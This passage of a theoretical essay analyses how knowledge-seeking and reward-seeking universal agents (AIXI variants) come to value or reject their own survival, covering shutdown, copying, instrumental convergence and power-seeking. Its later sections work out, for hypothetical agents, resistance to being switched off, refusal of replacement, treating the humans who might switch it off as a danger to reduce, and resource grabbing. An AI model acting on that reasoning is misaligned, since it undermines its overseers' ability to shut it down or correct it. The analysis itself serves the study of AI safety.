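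Every policy provably has the same value in both environments. A policy's value is a sum over possible histories, in which each reward is multiplied by its weight and its probability. Histories without the death observation have the same probabilities in both environments. The new histories, in which the agent has died, add only terms with a reward of zero, so the sum doesn't change.

A reward seeker with missing probability therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though nobody wrote that number into its goal. It also doesn't need an explicit concept of death to account for the risk of dying.

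### When a reward seeker avoids death and when it seeks it

The next two theorems concern an agent that already knows the true environment. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no real decision to make.

If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. Such an action is worth zero, because no reward follows it. Some other action has a non-zero value, which must be positive, so the agent prefers that one.

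This covers certain death only. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with a smaller risk. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a one in two chance that the environment ends first. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth

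2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. But if the chance of ending were one in ten, action 2 would be worth about 1.64 and the agent would take the risk every time.

If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because death is still worth zero and every other action is worth less.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can earn 0.5 at each, so living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent chooses to die. Normally, subtracting a constant from every reward changes no decision, because every possible future has the same number of steps and loses the same amount. But a future that ends early has fewer steps, so it loses less. Leike states that rescaling rewards is harmless if the environment's probabilities sum to one.

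An explicit death-state avoids the problem if its reward shifts along with the others. Ten steps of death are then worth −10, which is less than −5, so the agent chooses to live.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, so it would not keep improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The agent would also act as soon as it found a way to die, which may happen long before it becomes dangerous to anyone, or too late.

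### Survivors grow more confident

An agent that has to learn about its environment must estimate the risk of death from experience, but it can't have experienced its own death. Martin and colleagues work out how this affects its beliefs.

Suppose the true world is risky, and the agent's list also contains a safe twin of it. The twin is the normalised version, which makes the same predictions except that its probabilities add up to one. Each time the agent survives a step, the odds of the risky world against the safe twin are multiplied by the true chance of survival:

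new odds = old odds · (1 − L)

Here L is the risky world's shortfall at that step. The odds can therefore only fall or stay the same. An agent might start out 90 per cent sure it is in the risky world, with the twin as the only alternative. After surviving 40 steps with a 10 per cent risk of death at each, it would be only about 12 per cent sure, even though the true risk is still 10 per cent. Only death could count as evidence for the risky world, and the agent can't update after it dies. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

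They also prove that if the true world is computable and the agent uses the Solomonoff prior, its estimated probability of death goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. They add up the expected squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the safe twin's over all steps. The total is at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. Because this is finite, the differences must shrink to zero. The twin has no missing probability, so the mixture's missing probability goes to zero too.

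The limit describes survivors. With a 10 per cent risk at every step, only about one agent in 38,000 lasts 100 steps.

The estimate also doesn't necessarily decrease for actions the agent avoids. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can always stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it. The agent never jumps, and while it stays put, the risky world and its safe twin would produce the same observations, so it can't learn which one it is in. It becomes sure that it will survive as long as it stays put, but it still believes that jumping might kill it.

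Neither result about beliefs depends on rewards, and both hold for any sequence of actions, so they also apply to a knowledge seeker with the same prior. If a knowledge seeker survives a risky experiment many times, it will rate the next run as safer than the last, even if the danger is the same.

Martin and colleagues prove their theorems about avoiding and seeking death only for agents that maximise reward. The calculations below are new, and put missing probability and death-states into the utilities of the three knowledge-seeking agents.

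### The square agent: death as perfect knowledge

The square agent's utility is the negative of the mixture probability of its history at a single future date. Once the agent has seen all three lamps in the corridor, its utility is −1/8.

Suppose the agent can also press a button that is certain to kill it. If we represent death as missing probability, no history reaches the future date after the button is pressed, so the expected utility of pressing it is a sum with no terms, which is 0. This is better than −1/8, so the agent presses the button. No amount of learning would change this choice. An endless series of discoveries would move the expected utility of surviving toward 0, but it would stay negative because the mixture probability of a possible history is always above zero.

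If death is instead a state with one predictable observation, the result reverses. An agent that presses the button at the start learns nothing more, so the probability of its history stays at 1 and its utility is −1. The agent therefore prefers to look at the lamps.

Adding 1 to every utility, to fit the range that Ring and Orseau declare, changes no decision as long as all histories reach the future date. With missing probability it does change decisions, just as shifting the rewards did:

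| Lamps already seen | See the remaining lamps | Die, as missing probability | Die, as a death-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, original utility | −1/8 | 0 | −1 |
| 2, original utility | −1/8 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 3, original utility | −1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 0, utility plus 1 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, utility plus 1 | 7/8 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3, utility plus 1 | 7/8 | 0 | 7/8 |

With the added 1, the agent avoids certain death under both representations, but for different reasons. When death is represented as a death-state, an agent that has seen two lamps loses 1/8 by dying, the value of the lamp it hasn't seen. An agent that has seen all three loses nothing, so it is indifferent to dying.

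When death is represented as missing probability, the agent that has seen all three lamps loses 7/8 by dying, even though it has nothing left to learn. Its knowledge counts only at a future date, so it has to stay alive until then to get credit for what it already knows. Since that date moves later at every step, the agent will always want to survive, for reasons unrelated to further learning.

The same thing happens to reward seekers under an older definition of AIXI's value, which counts rewards only in histories that continue indefinitely. In Leike's example, one action brings a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other brings a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the older definition takes the tiny reward because it does not count the reward of 1, which is followed by the end of the environment.

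Ring and Orseau's conclusion that the knowledge seeker tries to survive depends on representing death as a state in which the agent still receives predictable observations. If some of the candidate programs instead stop producing observations, the same utility function favors death.

### The entropy-seeking agent: risk as a source of surprise

The entropy-seeking agent's utility is never negative, so it doesn't have the square agent's problem with certain death, but it can be attracted to a risk of death.

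Suppose the agent looks one step ahead, and there is an action that it will survive with probability p. If it survives, it will see something it could otherwise have predicted with certainty. With missing probability, the observation has a mixture probability of p, so if it arrives it is worth −log₂ p bits. It arrives with probability p, so the expected utility is

−p · log₂ p

In a death-state, the first death observation also counts. It has probability 1 − p, so it adds −(1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

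| Chance of surviving | Expected entropy, death as missing probability (bits) | Expected entropy, death as an observation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 90% | 0.137 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 37% | 0.531 | 0.951 |
| 10% | 0.332 | 0.469 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can predict everything else around it, safe actions have no value to it, so it will choose a risky one. If death is represented as missing probability, the agent prefers a 63 per cent chance of death. If death counts as an observation, it prefers a 50 per cent chance, which it values as much as a fair coin toss. Adding a death-state therefore makes the risk more attractive.

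The agent can prefer a dangerous experiment to a safe version of it. Looking at a lamp it hasn't seen is worth 1 bit. If death is represented as missing probability, looking at the same lamp with a 26 per cent chance of death is worth 1.06 bits. The agent stops preferring the risk when the safe experiment offers more than about 1.44 bits (the base-2 logarithm of e), because any added risk then lowers the expected utility. If death is represented as a death-state, the preference shrinks but never disappears. For the lamp, the agent would most like "on", "off" and "dead" to be equally likely, which is worth 1.58 bits. If a safe observation already has 256 equally likely values, the agent still prefers to add a 1 in 257 chance of dying.

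Adding 1 to the square utility leaves a similar attraction to risking death. Consider the case where death is represented as missing probability and a one-step square agent, at the start of its history, is uncertain only about whether it will survive the next step. If it survives with probability p, its expected utility is p(1 − p), which is highest when it has an even chance of dying.

Leike gives an example in which this effect spoils an agent's choice of experiment. There are two equally likely worlds and two actions. Action α produces a 0 in the first world and a 1 in the second, but only with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. Action β produces a 0 in both worlds with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment ends. Only α can tell the agent which world it is in. The expected entropies are

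α: 2 · 0.05 · log₂ 20 ≈ 0.432

β: 0.5 · log₂ 2 = 0.5

so an entropy-seeking agent that looks one step ahead takes β and learns nothing. If β were perfectly safe, its result would be fully predictable and worth 0 bits, and the agent would take α. It prefers β only because β might end the environment.

Normalising the mixture corrects the choice, since α is then worth 1 bit and β is worth nothing. But it also removes the agent's estimate of the danger, which is 90 per cent for α and 50 per cent for β. Leike's definitions of the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents assume that the mixture's probabilities sum to one. Under those definitions, an agent can foresee death only as a state that keeps producing observations.

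### The information-seeking agent: whether dying teaches anything

The information-seeking agent values a risk only if it can learn something from the result. Suppose it stands above a drop and is equally likely to be in a world where the fall is certain to be harmless or one where it is certain to be fatal.

If death counts as an observation, both outcomes tell the agent which world it is in, so jumping is worth one bit. If death is missing probability, the agent learns the answer only when it lands:

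0.5 · 1 bit + 0.5 · 0 bits = 0.5 bits

If the agent looks one step ahead and could safely gain 0.7 bits from another experiment, it jumps when death brings a blank screen but does the other experiment when death brings nothing. The effect is proportionally larger when death is unlikely. A lever with a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent is worth 0.081 bits if death brings a blank screen, but only 0.014 bits if it brings nothing.

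These values match the entropy-seeking agent's because the agent is uncertain only about which world it is in. The two agents differ if the risk is the same in every candidate world. Suppose the agent is certain that a worn rope breaks half the time. It learns nothing about the world from swinging on the rope, whether it survives or not, so the information gain is zero under both representations. The entropy-seeking agent would still value the swing at 0.5 bits, or at 1 bit if death counts as an observation.

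In Leike's example, the information-seeking agent takes α, which offers it 0.1 bits, while β offers none. The earlier paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* warns more broadly that knowledge-seeking agents may fail to seek knowledge if their mixtures are not normalised. Whether this applies to the information seeker depends on how one measures information gain. The two measures described earlier, the drop in uncertainty and the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, have the same average when probabilities add up to one, but their averages can differ when probabilities add up to less.

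Take the earlier example of three worlds with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and suppose an action is fatal in the most likely one. In the other two, the agent survives and sees the same thing, which raises its uncertainty from 0.92 bits to 1 bit. The values of the action are:

| How death and information are represented | Value of the action (bits) |
|---|---|
| Death as an observation, either measure | 0.72 |
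| Death as missing probability, divergence of beliefs | 0.46 |
| Death as missing probability, drop in uncertainty | −0.02 |

An agent that measures knowledge gained by the drop in its uncertainty would rather do nothing than take this action, because its uncertainty would rise if it survived. Death would have removed a lot of uncertainty, but that reduction doesn't count when death is represented as missing probability. The divergence measure is safer here because it can't be negative for any observation.

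### When a drive to survive follows

Each of these agents can face a choice between certain death and continuing to learn. The table applies when the information seeker uses the divergence measure and the horizon covers something the agent could still observe.

| Utility | Certain death as missing probability | Certain death as a death-state |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Seeks it | Avoids it while there is more to learn |
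| Square plus 1 | Avoids it even with nothing left to learn | Avoids it while there is more to learn |
| Entropy, counted as it arrives | Avoids it while anything is unpredictable | Avoids it while anything is unpredictable |
| Information gain, counted as it arrives | Avoids it while there is more to learn | Avoids it while there is more to learn |

For the last two, it matters that knowledge is counted as it arrives. If an entropy-seeking agent instead counted its total knowledge at a future date, the agent in the corridor with three bits would lose all three by dying before that date. With death represented as missing probability, it would then try to stay alive for the same reason as the square agent with 1 added.

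The wish to learn can therefore produce a drive to survive on its own only if death is worth no more than a future without discoveries and does not take away credit for discoveries the agent has already made. The information-seeking agent meets both conditions under either representation if it counts its gains as they arrive. This fits the finding of Orseau and colleagues that the agent avoids inescapable traps, such as a death-state.

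### Whether missing probability means death

Wyeth and Hutter, the latter also an author of the 2016 paper, question the premise behind much of this. Their paper extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, including those of Orseau's knowledge seekers. This requires deciding what a history is worth when some of the agent's candidate worlds predict its beginning and then stop predicting.

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. The mixture has missing probability because nobody can filter out the programs that stop producing output. A program might predict the weather correctly for a hundred days and then get stuck in a loop. The agent would lose a source of predictions, but the loop is no evidence that the agent will die on day 101.

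Interpreting the missing probability as death does have some basis, though. Suppose a program simulates a whole physical world and outputs whatever a robot's sensors record. If a rock crushes the robot, the program can go on simulating the world but has nothing more to output, so the end of its output does represent death. However, the mixture combines the missing probability from such programs with that from programs that are merely stuck. Martin and colleagues show that a semimeasure can represent any pattern of death risks, but it doesn't follow that the missing probability in a universal mixture is a good estimate of the agent's actual risk.

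Wyeth and Hutter instead treat missing probability as ignorance. In the hatch example, the probability of darkness could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the probability of light from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how one divides the missing 0.2 between them. The agent judges each plan by the division that is worst for that plan. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this worst case with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to one.

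For a reward seeker whose rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as the death reading. The worst that could follow the silence is zero reward forever, and death also has a value of zero. So we can't tell which reading is right from the behaviour of a standard reward seeker.

The readings give different results when zero isn't a possible reward. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation after the silence is a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the risky policy is then worth more than it was under the death reading. Working through their definition gives 4/3 instead of 2/3. The safe policy is still worth 1, so the agent now takes action 2 every time.

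Negative rewards also have a different effect if the agent treats missing probability as ignorance rather than death. With ten steps left, rewards of −0.5 per step and a lowest possible reward of −1, the agent assumes the worst and values the "fatal" action at −10. It therefore prefers to continue, which it values at −5. The theorem that agents with negative rewards seek death holds only if missing probability means death.

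The ignorance reading makes missing probability more attractive to knowledge seekers. Suppose the mixture gives one observation a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest missing. The worst case for a one-step entropy seeker is that the predicted observation arrives, which is worth 1 bit, compared with 0.5 bits under the death reading. The agent therefore seeks situations where its candidate worlds have stopped making predictions. This is sensible curiosity about a gap in its models if the programs for those worlds are merely stuck, but it is fatal if they stopped because the agent would be dead.

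Wyeth and Hutter were surprised to find that the ignorance reading can make values easier to approximate. For suitable utilities, a computer can approach the agent's value from below, which isn't possible in general under the death reading when rewards can be negative. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the mixture instead.

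Their general definition also offers a way to keep the death reading without its odd consequences for knowledge seekers. The designer can assign a utility to every history that ends, as long as no utility is negative and utilities vary continuously, so that very distant events make very little difference. For a square agent with 1 added, a natural choice is to value an ended history by the knowledge the agent had when it ended. In the corridor, dying after seeing zero, two or three lamps would then be worth 0, 3/4 or 7/8 respectively, the same as in the death-state. An agent that had seen two lamps would lose 1/8 by dying, and one that had seen all three would lose nothing.

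## Calculating what survival is worth to a knowledge seeker

Suppose an information-seeking agent counts its gains as they arrive, and death ends its learning without adding or removing any utility. Staying alive is then worth exactly the information the agent still expects to gain within its horizon. If it expects to learn twelve more bits by staying alive, it will turn down a fatal experiment that offers eleven bits and accept one that offers thirteen.

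The calculation works because expected information adds up from step to step. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, proved this and used it to plan exploration. An action's value is the information it should bring at once, plus the expected value of the position it leads to, with one step fewer to go. To include death, suppose the action kills the agent with probability q just after the agent receives its observation. Then

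value of the action = immediate gain + (1 − q) · value of the remaining steps

The risk therefore reduces the agent's expected future learning by q times what it could still have learned. This assumes that q is the same in every candidate world, so that neither dying nor surviving is itself informative.

The gains add up only in expectation. Sun and colleagues had a learner observe 1,000 samples from a source with three possible values. The sum of its one-step gains rose steadily, but the distance between its current and original beliefs rose and fell, because some samples moved its beliefs back towards the original ones. An agent that scored itself by that distance could lose points by making an observation, but it would still have no reason to stop, because the expected change from a further observation is never negative.

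The value of survival can't exceed the agent's remaining uncertainty, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes as "the expected number of bits still to be learned". It also can't exceed the amount of information the agent has time to observe, which is at most ten bits if each observation has two possible values and the horizon is ten steps.

### A risky look at three horizons

Suppose an agent has three bits left to learn. The safe course gives the agent one bit per step. At the first step only, it can instead take a risky look that gives it two bits at once and then kills it with probability q. If it survives, it learns the third bit at the next step.

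| Horizon | Safe course (bits) | Risky look (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 2 | Takes the risk, even if death is certain |
| 2 steps | 2 | 3 − q | Takes the risk unless death is certain |
| 3 steps or more | 3 | 3 − q | Refuses any risk |

With a horizon of one step, the agent loses nothing by dying, because it doesn't count anything that happens later. With two steps, it accepts even a 90 per cent chance of death, because the risky look yields an expected 2.1 bits and the safe course yields only 2. With three steps, the agent can learn everything by the safe course, and the risky look can only help it learn the same things sooner.

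The refusal at three steps depends on how little there is to learn. If the unknown were practically unlimited, the risky look would put the agent one bit ahead, and death would cost it one bit for each of the remaining m − 1 steps. The agent would then take the risk whenever

q < 1/(m − 1)

With a horizon of 101 steps, the agent would accept any risk below 1 per cent. A longer horizon makes it more careful, but it would still take some gambles.

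Geometric discounting also leaves some tolerance for risk, even with only three bits to learn, because early information is worth more. If each step of delay multiplies the value of information by γ, the safe course is worth 1 + γ + γ² and the risky look is worth 2 + (1 − q)γ. The agent takes the look if

q < (1 − γ²)/γ

For γ = 0.99, the limit is about 2 per cent. If γ is below about 0.62, the agent is so impatient that it accepts certain death.

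### Fixed and moving horizons

Leike lets the end of the horizon depend on the current time step. This covers both an agent whose horizon ends at a fixed time and one whose horizon moves forward as time passes.

Sun and colleagues first consider an agent with a fixed, known life span. At every step, it plans for the steps that remain, so its interest in survival shrinks as the end approaches. An agent with three steps to live refuses the risky look at the start, but at its last step it would take the look even if that meant certain death.

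Letting the horizon move forward with the agent doesn't change the choices in the table, because the agent decides using only its present window. But it changes how much information a bad decision can lose over a lifetime. An agent with only one step to live loses nothing by taking a fatal look. An agent that always looks one step ahead makes the same choice and dies with two bits, when the safe course would have given it three. It would have valued the third bit later, but that bit was outside its window when it chose.

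A moving horizon can also protect the agent. Suppose the unknown is unlimited, the risky look is available at every step, and q is 0.6. With two steps left, the best plan is to play safe first and then take the risky look, for a total of 3 bits. Taking the risky look both times is worth only 2.8 bits. An agent with a fixed end date therefore plays safe until its last step, then takes the risky look. An agent that always plans two steps ahead keeps postponing the risky look, as it would the lever that might be fatal, and so plays safe forever. If q were 0.4, the agent with the moving horizon would take the risky look at every step. It could expect 5 bits in total before it died, which the safe course would provide in five steps.

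### When the unknown runs out

In the corridor with three lamps, survival is worth three bits at the start, if the agent's horizon covers three steps, and nothing once the agent has seen every lamp. By contrast, survival is always worth 50 units of reward to a reward seeker that receives 0.5 per step and looks 100 steps ahead, however long it has been running.

An agent with nothing left to learn is indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to resist or to help. This holds only when the expected information is exactly zero. An agent that still expects to learn a thousandth of a bit will resist if it loses no information by doing so. As less remains to be learned, the agent will give up less to survive, but it also has fewer other uses for its time. A designer could prevent this resistance by adding a small penalty for it. A penalty equivalent to a hundredth of a bit would be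 enough once the agent expected to learn less than that.

Whether a rich world ever runs out of information for an agent depends on the agent's beliefs and horizon. Sun and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The expected information from T tosses grows with the logarithm of T, so it has no upper limit, and no finite number of tosses will reveal the bias exactly.

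But the information comes more and more slowly. For large T, the total is about half the base-2 logarithm of T, less 0.6 bits, which is about 4.4 bits after 1,000 tosses and 9.4 bits after a million. An agent that looks 100 tosses ahead can therefore expect to gain about 0.07 bits from those tosses after its first 1,000, and less than 0.0001 bits after its first million. The value of survival approaches zero for this agent, even though there is always more to learn.

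This changes if the horizon grows with age. Suppose an agent always looks ahead by 99 times the number of tosses it has already seen. By the end of that horizon, it will have seen 100 times as many tosses and gained about 3.3 more bits, whether it started from a thousand tosses or a million. Its drive to survive therefore doesn't fade, although the coin and the agent's knowledge of it are the same as before.

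A universal agent, by contrast, gives a positive starting weight to every bias that a program can specify, so the starting weight of the true world limits how much the agent can learn in total. For a complicated world, that limit may be billions of bits.

Sun and colleagues give another example, in which the environment becomes more informative over time. An agent faces a growing list of gambling machines, and the newer machines have more possible outcomes. The list grows so fast that the available information increases faster than any geometric discount can reduce its value, so the value of exploring becomes infinite. They conclude that an infinite horizon makes sense only if the environment's information content, or the growth of that content, has a limit.

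Even in a world with a limit, the drive to survive needn't fall smoothly, so an observer who sees an agent lose interest in its own survival can't assume it will stay that way. Suppose an agent has examined everything except a wall, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an archive of 1,000 unknown bits lies behind it. Its remaining uncertainty is about 10 bits, almost all of it about what the archive contains. If it opens the wall and finds nothing, survival becomes worthless. If it finds the archive, survival becomes worth 1,000 bits, assuming it has time to read them.

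### Successors and copies

A knowledge seeker's utility depends on a single stream of actions and observations, so a discovery counts only if it enters that stream. New code running in the agent's own body can extend the stream, but a perfect copy on another machine adds nothing to it unless the copy sends back what it finds.

Suppose an agent has one step left before it shuts down permanently. It can look at one more lamp, or it can send its notes to a successor on another machine and save the successor from rediscovering a thousand bits. The agent looks at the lamp, because it values only the knowledge it gains itself. For the same reason, it won't agree to an early shutdown so that a better investigator can replace it, even if the world as a whole would then contain more knowledge.

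Designers could change the definition to count other agents' discoveries, but they would have to decide which agents to include. Orseau told Muehlhauser in 2013 that an artificial intelligence able to split itself across many computers and robots might be hard to identify as a single entity. Orseau (2014) models this problem in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, where agents occupy "slots", roughly robotic bodies, and the environment can copy or delete the agents. The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, is about whether an agent would choose to transfer or copy itself to new hardware.

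What survival is worth to an agent depends on which future observations it treats as its own. Orseau compares a slot-centred agent, which counts only what happens in one slot, with a copy-centred agent, which gives equal weight to all its direct copies. Both seek reward and know the true environment. Suppose a machine can move an agent's program to another slot and erase the original at once, and that staying put earns R′ per step while moving earns R. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′, but the slot-centred agent never moves, however large R is.

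The copy-centred agent becomes much more reluctant if the original stays active for one more step, receives no reward, and is then deleted. Half of the agent's weight now goes to the copy that collects R and continues, and half to the one that gets nothing. If V is the value of making this transfer at every step, then

V = ½ · (R + γV), so V = R/(2 − γ)

Staying put is worth R′/(1 − γ), so the agent transfers only if

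R > R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the new slot has to give 101 times as much reward. AIXI, which has no information about slots, makes the transfer whenever R is greater than R′, because it never expects to be the deleted copy. Orseau wonders whether this is an "anthropic bias". Survivors become more confident of surviving in a similar way, since no remaining copy has a deletion in its history.

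In a restricted set of possible worlds, a slot-centred version of AIXI continues to copy itself if it has always been copied, and refuses if it has never been copied. Orseau describes this as identity "defined by habituation".

These results concern reward. Designers of a knowledge-seeking agent would also have to decide what to do when two copies learn the same thing. Suppose one lamp remains, and a copy on another machine is certain to look at it. The original could stay alive and look too, or someone could create another copy that would look.

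| What counts as knowledge | Value of the original surviving to look | Value of creating a further copy |
|---|---|---|
| The original's own observations | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The sum of what every copy learns | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All the copies' discoveries, each counted once | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the agent adds up the knowledge gained by each of its copies, it has a reason to fill the world with duplicates that all make the same observation. If it counts each discovery only once, a copy has no reason to resist being switched off when others will do its work. The group still has a reason to keep at least one copy working for as long as there is something left to discover.

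### Do most goals imply self-preservation?

The knowledge seeker illustrates a more general idea. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems with very different goals would develop some of the same drives, including a drive to protect themselves, because a system that no longer works can't pursue its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain means are useful for so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

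In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as survival or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably try to get them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that the agents would go so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad is sceptical of the last claim. He points out that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

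For a knowledge seeker, Goal Realization holds whenever the agent can learn something within its horizon by staying alive. Goal Pursuit follows almost immediately, because the agent maximises expected utility by definition and has no other goal that could restrain it. Thorstad's reply about the bank therefore doesn't apply to this agent, though it would apply to one that valued other things besides knowledge, as human scientists do.

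Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs further assumptions about the world, because the agent must expect to learn more by taking control than by leaving people alone, after allowing for the risk of failure. For example, an agent that has three bits to learn and a safe way to learn them has no reason to take control.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the general argument in 2021. Their theorems show that, for agents rewarded for reaching certain states of the world, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose, for example, that an agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while an agent that remains on can choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to one of those three. So three-quarters of the reward functions favour staying on.

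This counting argument doesn't carry over directly to utilities over histories. In a deterministic world with two buttons, an agent with ten presses left has 1,024 possible sequences of presses. Each sequence produces exactly one history, whether the screen responds to the presses or stays blank forever. If we assigned utilities to all these histories at random, the best one would be as likely to have a blank screen as a working one. Most utility assignments would favour survival only if death also took away the agent's choice of buttons, because then only one history would remain after death.

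The knowledge seeker avoids the blank screen because its utilities aren't distributed at random, and every history in which the screen is predictably blank brings it zero bits. Its drive to survive therefore follows from its own utility function, even where the claim about most utility functions fails.

The argument for preserving one's goal carries over more easily, because Everitt and colleagues proved their version for realistic agents with utilities over histories.

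Thorstad also objects that many of the theorems assume too little about the people who design the agents. He cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow which suggests that, without such assumptions, Goal Pursuit holds only for preserving options, preserving one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. The entropy-seeking agent is an exception even to the last, since it may prefer to leave more to chance.

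*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines how badly an agent's goals would have to go wrong for the catastrophic claim to hold. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of humans losing control, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". He doubts that advanced systems would be so badly flawed, partly because language models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

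That reply shows that the model could recognise the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it were pursuing a goal. A universal knowledge seeker could learn to predict people's moral judgements as accurately as any other pattern in its observations, but it would give those judgements no weight when choosing its actions, because its utility counts only information. Thorstad can reasonably ask why anyone would build such an agent, but if someone did, it would be an extreme case of underweighting.

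### Curiosity and empowerment

In the arguments above, survival and power are means to some other end. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can also follow directly from an agent's drive to explore. They warn that this applies even to an "AI scientist" that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that result from them. An agent that can press any one of eight keys has three bits of empowerment if each key produces a different letter, and none if they all produce the same one.

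Hayashi and Takahashi work with Self-AIXI, a reward-seeking agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. Their version adds a term that pushes the agent's predictions of its own actions towards the actions of an optimal policy. They then rewrite empowerment so that this term appears in it:

variational empowerment = true empowerment − gap between the predicted and the optimal policy

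As Self-AIXI learns, the gap goes to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment and will therefore seek states in which it has many options.

The conclusion about behaviour doesn't follow from the equation. Closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate, but it doesn't raise the true empowerment. If the agent is in a room where every action has the same result, its true empowerment is zero. Once it predicts its own policy perfectly, its variational empowerment is also zero, which is the maximum possible in that room. Nothing in the derivation gives the agent a reason to leave. To show that it seeks power, one would have to show that it prefers rooms with higher true empowerment.

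The paper also treats empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same thing, although they can differ completely. An agent that already knows what each of the eight keys does has three bits of empowerment and nothing to learn. The robot on a train, with a camera pointed at an unfamiliar landscape, may learn a great deal without being able to influence anything it sees. An information-seeking agent therefore prefers the train to the keyboard, and an agent that maximises empowerment has the opposite preference.

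Hayashi and Takahashi support their claim with an example in which an agent chooses between two regions that pay the same reward in the short term. The first offers more actions and at least partial knowledge, and the second offers fewer actions and less information. They suggest that an agent concerned only with reward might be indifferent, but an agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the first. The first region is better for both control and information, so we can't tell from the example which of the two the agent wants. A reward seeker with a long horizon might also choose it, because the extra options could bring higher rewards later.

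The paper contains no experiments, and Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual. Their warning about the curious scientist may still be right, but for the ordinary instrumental reason that a knowledge seeker wants control when control lets it make observations it couldn't otherwise make. It has no use for control over things it already understands.

### What a long-lived knowledge seeker would want

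A resource is worth the extra information the agent expects to gain from it within its horizon. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits to learn, a horizon of 100 steps, and one camera that collects one bit per step. Each additional camera, from the second to the tenth, is worth 100 bits. An eleventh is worth nothing, because ten cameras already collect everything in time. If the same agent had a horizon of 1,000 steps, one camera would be enough.

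So a longer horizon can make a safe agent less inclined to acquire equipment. Under constant danger, though, the agent can't count on having that time. Sun and colleagues note that one can read a discount factor of γ as a chance of 1 − γ, at each step, that something forces the agent to leave its environment. With γ = 0.99 and one camera, the agent with 1,000 bits to learn can expect to collect only about 100 of them, however long its horizon. Either adding a second camera or halving the danger to 0.5 per cent per step would raise this to about 199 bits.

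A patient knowledge seeker would therefore put effort into protecting itself as well as into instruments. It would want energy, spare parts, shelter, backup power, and enough memory for a history that it can never safely shorten. If people might switch it off, they are part of the danger, and reducing the danger they pose has a value in bits, like any other safety measure. With only three bits left to learn, halving the danger would be worth about 0.015 bits, and the agent would give up very little to achieve it.

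A knowledge seeker's demand for raw materials would depend on what it had already studied. Thorstad describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a superintelligent agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and adds up the utility from each. The agent loses nothing by draining regions it is indifferent to, and it drains others if it can use their resources better elsewhere. A knowledge seeker doesn't fit the model exactly, because what it learns in one region may reveal something about another, so the utilities don't simply add up. But it becomes indifferent to a region once it has learned everything it can there.

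For example, suppose such an agent finds a library and needs fuel. While the books are unread, burning them would destroy information, so it has a reason to look for fuel elsewhere. After it has read them, their contents are in its history, and it loses nothing by burning them. It doesn't matter to the agent that people might want to read them.

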